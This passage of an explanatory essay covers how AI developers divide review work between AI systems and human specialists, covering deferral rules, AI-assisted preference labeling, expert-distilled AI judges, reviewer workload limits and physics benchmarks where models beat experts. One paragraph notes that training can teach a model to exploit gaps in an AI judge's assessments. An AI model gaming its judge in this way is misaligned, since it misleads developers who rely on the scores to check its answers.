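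Routing that works well on average can still be unfair to some groups. Mozannar and Sontag also simulated the moderation of tweets, including tweets in African-American English. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in that dialect 22.6 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. The simulated expert's gap was 3 points. When the researchers combined the two by comparing their confidence, the gap grew to 44.9 points. Their own method did not significantly reduce the gap. This can happen if the system sends the expert mostly tweets from one group and leaves the other group's to the classifier. A company therefore has to measure each group's errors after routing, because the separate judges' error rates don't predict them.

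Both methods need examples where the right answer and the expert's answer are known. Such examples are scarcest in the subjects with the fewest specialists. The basic methods also assume that a person performs equally well all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) drops that assumption and accounts for how each case an expert handles can make her less accurate on the next.

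### Dividing preference ratings between people and AI

The same idea can reduce the cost of rating answers for RLHF. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step procedure in which an AI first labels every pair of answers, and people then correct the labels most likely to be wrong.

1. A language model chooses the better answer in each pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those choices, then calculate how much higher it scores the chosen answer than the rejected one.
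3. A large gap suggests that the choice fits the general pattern. A small or negative gap suggests a mistake, so people relabel pairs from this range. Where the gap is most strongly negative, software simply reverses the choice.
4. The researchers train a new reward model on the corrected labels and those that are probably right, then repeat the process.

On two public datasets, this approach matched the quality of full human labeling with 6 to 7% of the human work. Models trained on the resulting data did better than models trained on human labels alone.

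The test used the datasets' human labels as the correct answers, so it couldn't detect the original raters' errors. The method also relies on wrong choices being unusual. If the AI always prefers the longer answer, the reward model will learn that pattern, and a long but wrong answer will show a large gap that wrongly suggests the choice was sound. The procedure includes human checks of some large-gap pairs, but they cover less than 0.1% of the data.

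*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that AI raters' preferences differed substantially from people's, and that length or the year of a citation could sway them. The paper recommends letting AI raters open the cited documents. Developers can also show AI raters how people decided similar cases. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI raters received nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators and up to eight labeled examples, and some could search the web.

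Before replacing human raters, a company can run the statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the AI each match the remaining people. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an AI judge of arguments matched the others at least as well as the excluded person did 84% of the time. But pairs of people agreed on only 56% of comparisons, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance if they choose between two arguments. The test measures whether an AI is at least as typical as a human rater, not whether it is right, so an AI that rewards tidy paragraphs will pass if most raters do the same.

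### Turning a specialist panel into an AI judge

A company could instead build an AI judge from the reasoning of specialists. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe such a method in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a report from the company Forum AI. The team shows senior specialists real AI answers and asks what they look for, what they compare and what would change their minds. It then uses the interviews to write standards with rating scales. A second, largely separate group of specialists uses the standards to label a set of answers, and engineers adjust the AI judge until it reproduces those labels. The standards stay fixed at this stage, so the engineers can't redefine a good answer to suit the judge.

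Two audits follow. The first measures how well specialists agree with one another when they apply the standards independently. The team requires a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The second compares the AI judge's labels with the specialists' agreed labels on new answers, and the target is an F1 score above 0.70.

| Judgment about AI answers on news and politics | Agreement between specialists (alpha) | AI judge against agreed labels (F1) |
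|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The specialists' agreement on political lean fell just short of the target. The AI judge's good score there means less because the judge learned to reproduce labels on which the specialists often differed. Only two specialists labeled each test set, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements.

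Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to build judges of source quality from a short description of the task, without the specialists' standards or labels. The specialist-based judge scored 0.79 at spotting bad sources on *Cohen's kappa*, another measure of agreement beyond chance, while the other two scored 0.30 and 0.03. The comparison favors the specialist-based judge because the specialists' categories also defined what counted as a bad source. Even that judge's ratings of the overall quality of an answer's sources had a correlation of only 0.37 with the specialists' ratings.

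The report argues that AI companies can't credibly grade their own products. The same objection applies to Forum AI's tests of its own judge, so an outside group should repeat them. That group should also recruit a different panel, because Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that equally qualified specialists might set different standards. Forum AI hasn't yet reported results for factual accuracy, which matters most in the ibuprofen case.

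A distilled judge can go out of date, and developers can tune models to score well with it. Forum AI keeps its test questions secret and plans to replace about a third of them over time. If a developer used such a judge as a reward in training, specialists would also need to recheck its verdicts on the new model's answers, because training can teach a model to exploit gaps in the judge's assessments.

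### Overloaded specialists and neglected items

Better routing can't help when every suitable specialist is already busy. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito, who cites this figure, proposes limiting how much work reaches reviewers. Software would estimate each submission's review time from counts of features such as pages and claims. Once the estimates reached a fixed total, further submissions would have to wait or meet some other condition. In simulations with assumed figures, this limit delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. In most runs it lost that advantage if the limit's effect wore off within about six years.

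A patent office needs such a limit because anyone can apply. An AI developer chooses how many answers to have rated, so it can send out fewer. If the cardiologists have time for only 60 careful reviews, those may be more useful than 1,000 guesses.

Some items get no attention even when specialists have time, like the articles that Wikipedia's reviewers kept opening and leaving undecided. Ranking by harm prevented per minute can make this worse. In the cardiology example, treatment plans always come last, so no specialist would ever review one. The company could reserve an hour a day for one plan instead of 15 dosage checks, which would prevent $240 of harm rather than $900. Giving up that $660 is worthwhile if the company's estimate for treatment plans might be badly wrong, because it can't learn how often generalists misjudge the plans until a specialist reads some.

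It also helps to assign neglected items to a named person and to give credit for the time each item takes. Specialists have good reason to avoid treatment plans if they earn the same for a dosage check, which takes less time.

### Specialists with a stake

A specialist close to an item may know more about it but also favor it, as Li found among reviewers of research grants. The deferral rule can account for this if the company measures how often such specialists are wrong, but the company will rarely have enough data to do so.

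When a specialist has a stake in the outcome, it is safer to ask them for evidence and let someone without a stake give the verdict. For example, a cardiologist who advises one chatbot company can still point to the guideline that contradicts a rival chatbot's answer about ibuprofen, and a generalist can read the guideline to confirm the contradiction. This works less well when the objection rests on experience that nobody else can verify, and a second cardiologist without ties to either company would then be a better judge.

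### Questions of value

The rule also assumes that a verdict can be wrong, but *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that preference ratings often have no true label. For instance, advice to the woman whose parents object to her marriage depends partly on the law and partly on how much weight her family's wishes deserve.

The company should therefore split the item. A specialist can correct the facts, and then a panel of people the answer would affect can judge the advice. A random panel of 12 has a 28% chance of including nobody from a community that makes up a tenth of the users, so the company may need to recruit from that community deliberately. It should also record the panel's vote count, because a 7–5 vote gives much less reason to impose one answer on everybody than a unanimous one.

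Goldfarb and colleagues instead refer deep disagreements to a larger group of experts and, if that group can't agree, take a majority vote. This gives the AI judge a label to learn from but hides that reasonable people differed. They plan to record such ambiguity in future. Even then, a larger panel of former officials, journalists and scholars wouldn't necessarily represent the people affected by the answer.

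### When the AI is better than the experts

In some subjects, sending an item to a specialist now makes the verdict less reliable. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. Without AI, a typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less, and physicists in neighboring specialties considerably longer. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and computing tools, solved 49 of the 50 for under $3 each on average.

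The model's score looked lower at first because its answers differed from the experts' on several other problems. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle mistakes. Once they corrected these, the model's answer was right in every case. If the experts had overruled the model, they would have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

The experts had a reason to recheck a solution only when the model disagreed with it, so a mistake they shared could have gone unnoticed. Such mistakes are probably few, since the answers were numbers that are hard to guess, but a faulty formula in a published paper could cause one.

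Other benchmarks have similar errors. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions from their own subfields that models had apparently got wrong. In three collections drawn from public exercises and exams, they attributed 148 of 152 cases to faults in the question, the official answer or the grading software, and the other four to the model.

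GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after physicists reviewed the 202 questions and kept 116. Dropping questions the model had failed could alone produce a rise that large, so the new score depends heavily on whether the physicists dropped the right ones. Specialists were also scarce. The team behind another benchmark left 14 of its 70 problems unreviewed because it lacked the people and expertise.

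A company that uses both a strong model and a specialist should investigate when they disagree. Suppose the model is right on 98% of problems, the specialist on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. Exactly one of them will be right on 11.6% of problems, and in 84% of those cases it will be the model. If the company always accepted the specialist's answer, accuracy would be 90%, compared with 98% for the model alone. If she instead looks for the step where the two solutions diverge, she may see which one is wrong, often faster than she could solve the problem from scratch. She can also test a formula with numbers or ask for a second derivation by another method.

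To know when to trust the model this much, the company needs to measure the model's accuracy on the same kind of task. TheoPhysEval covers well-defined calculations with checkable answers. Chandra and colleagues say that physicists still need to decide which problems are worth solving, because the agents they have used tend to propose new problems full of details that people find uninteresting. In theoretical physics, it would currently be sensible to give the model most calculations and have a physicist choose the problems.
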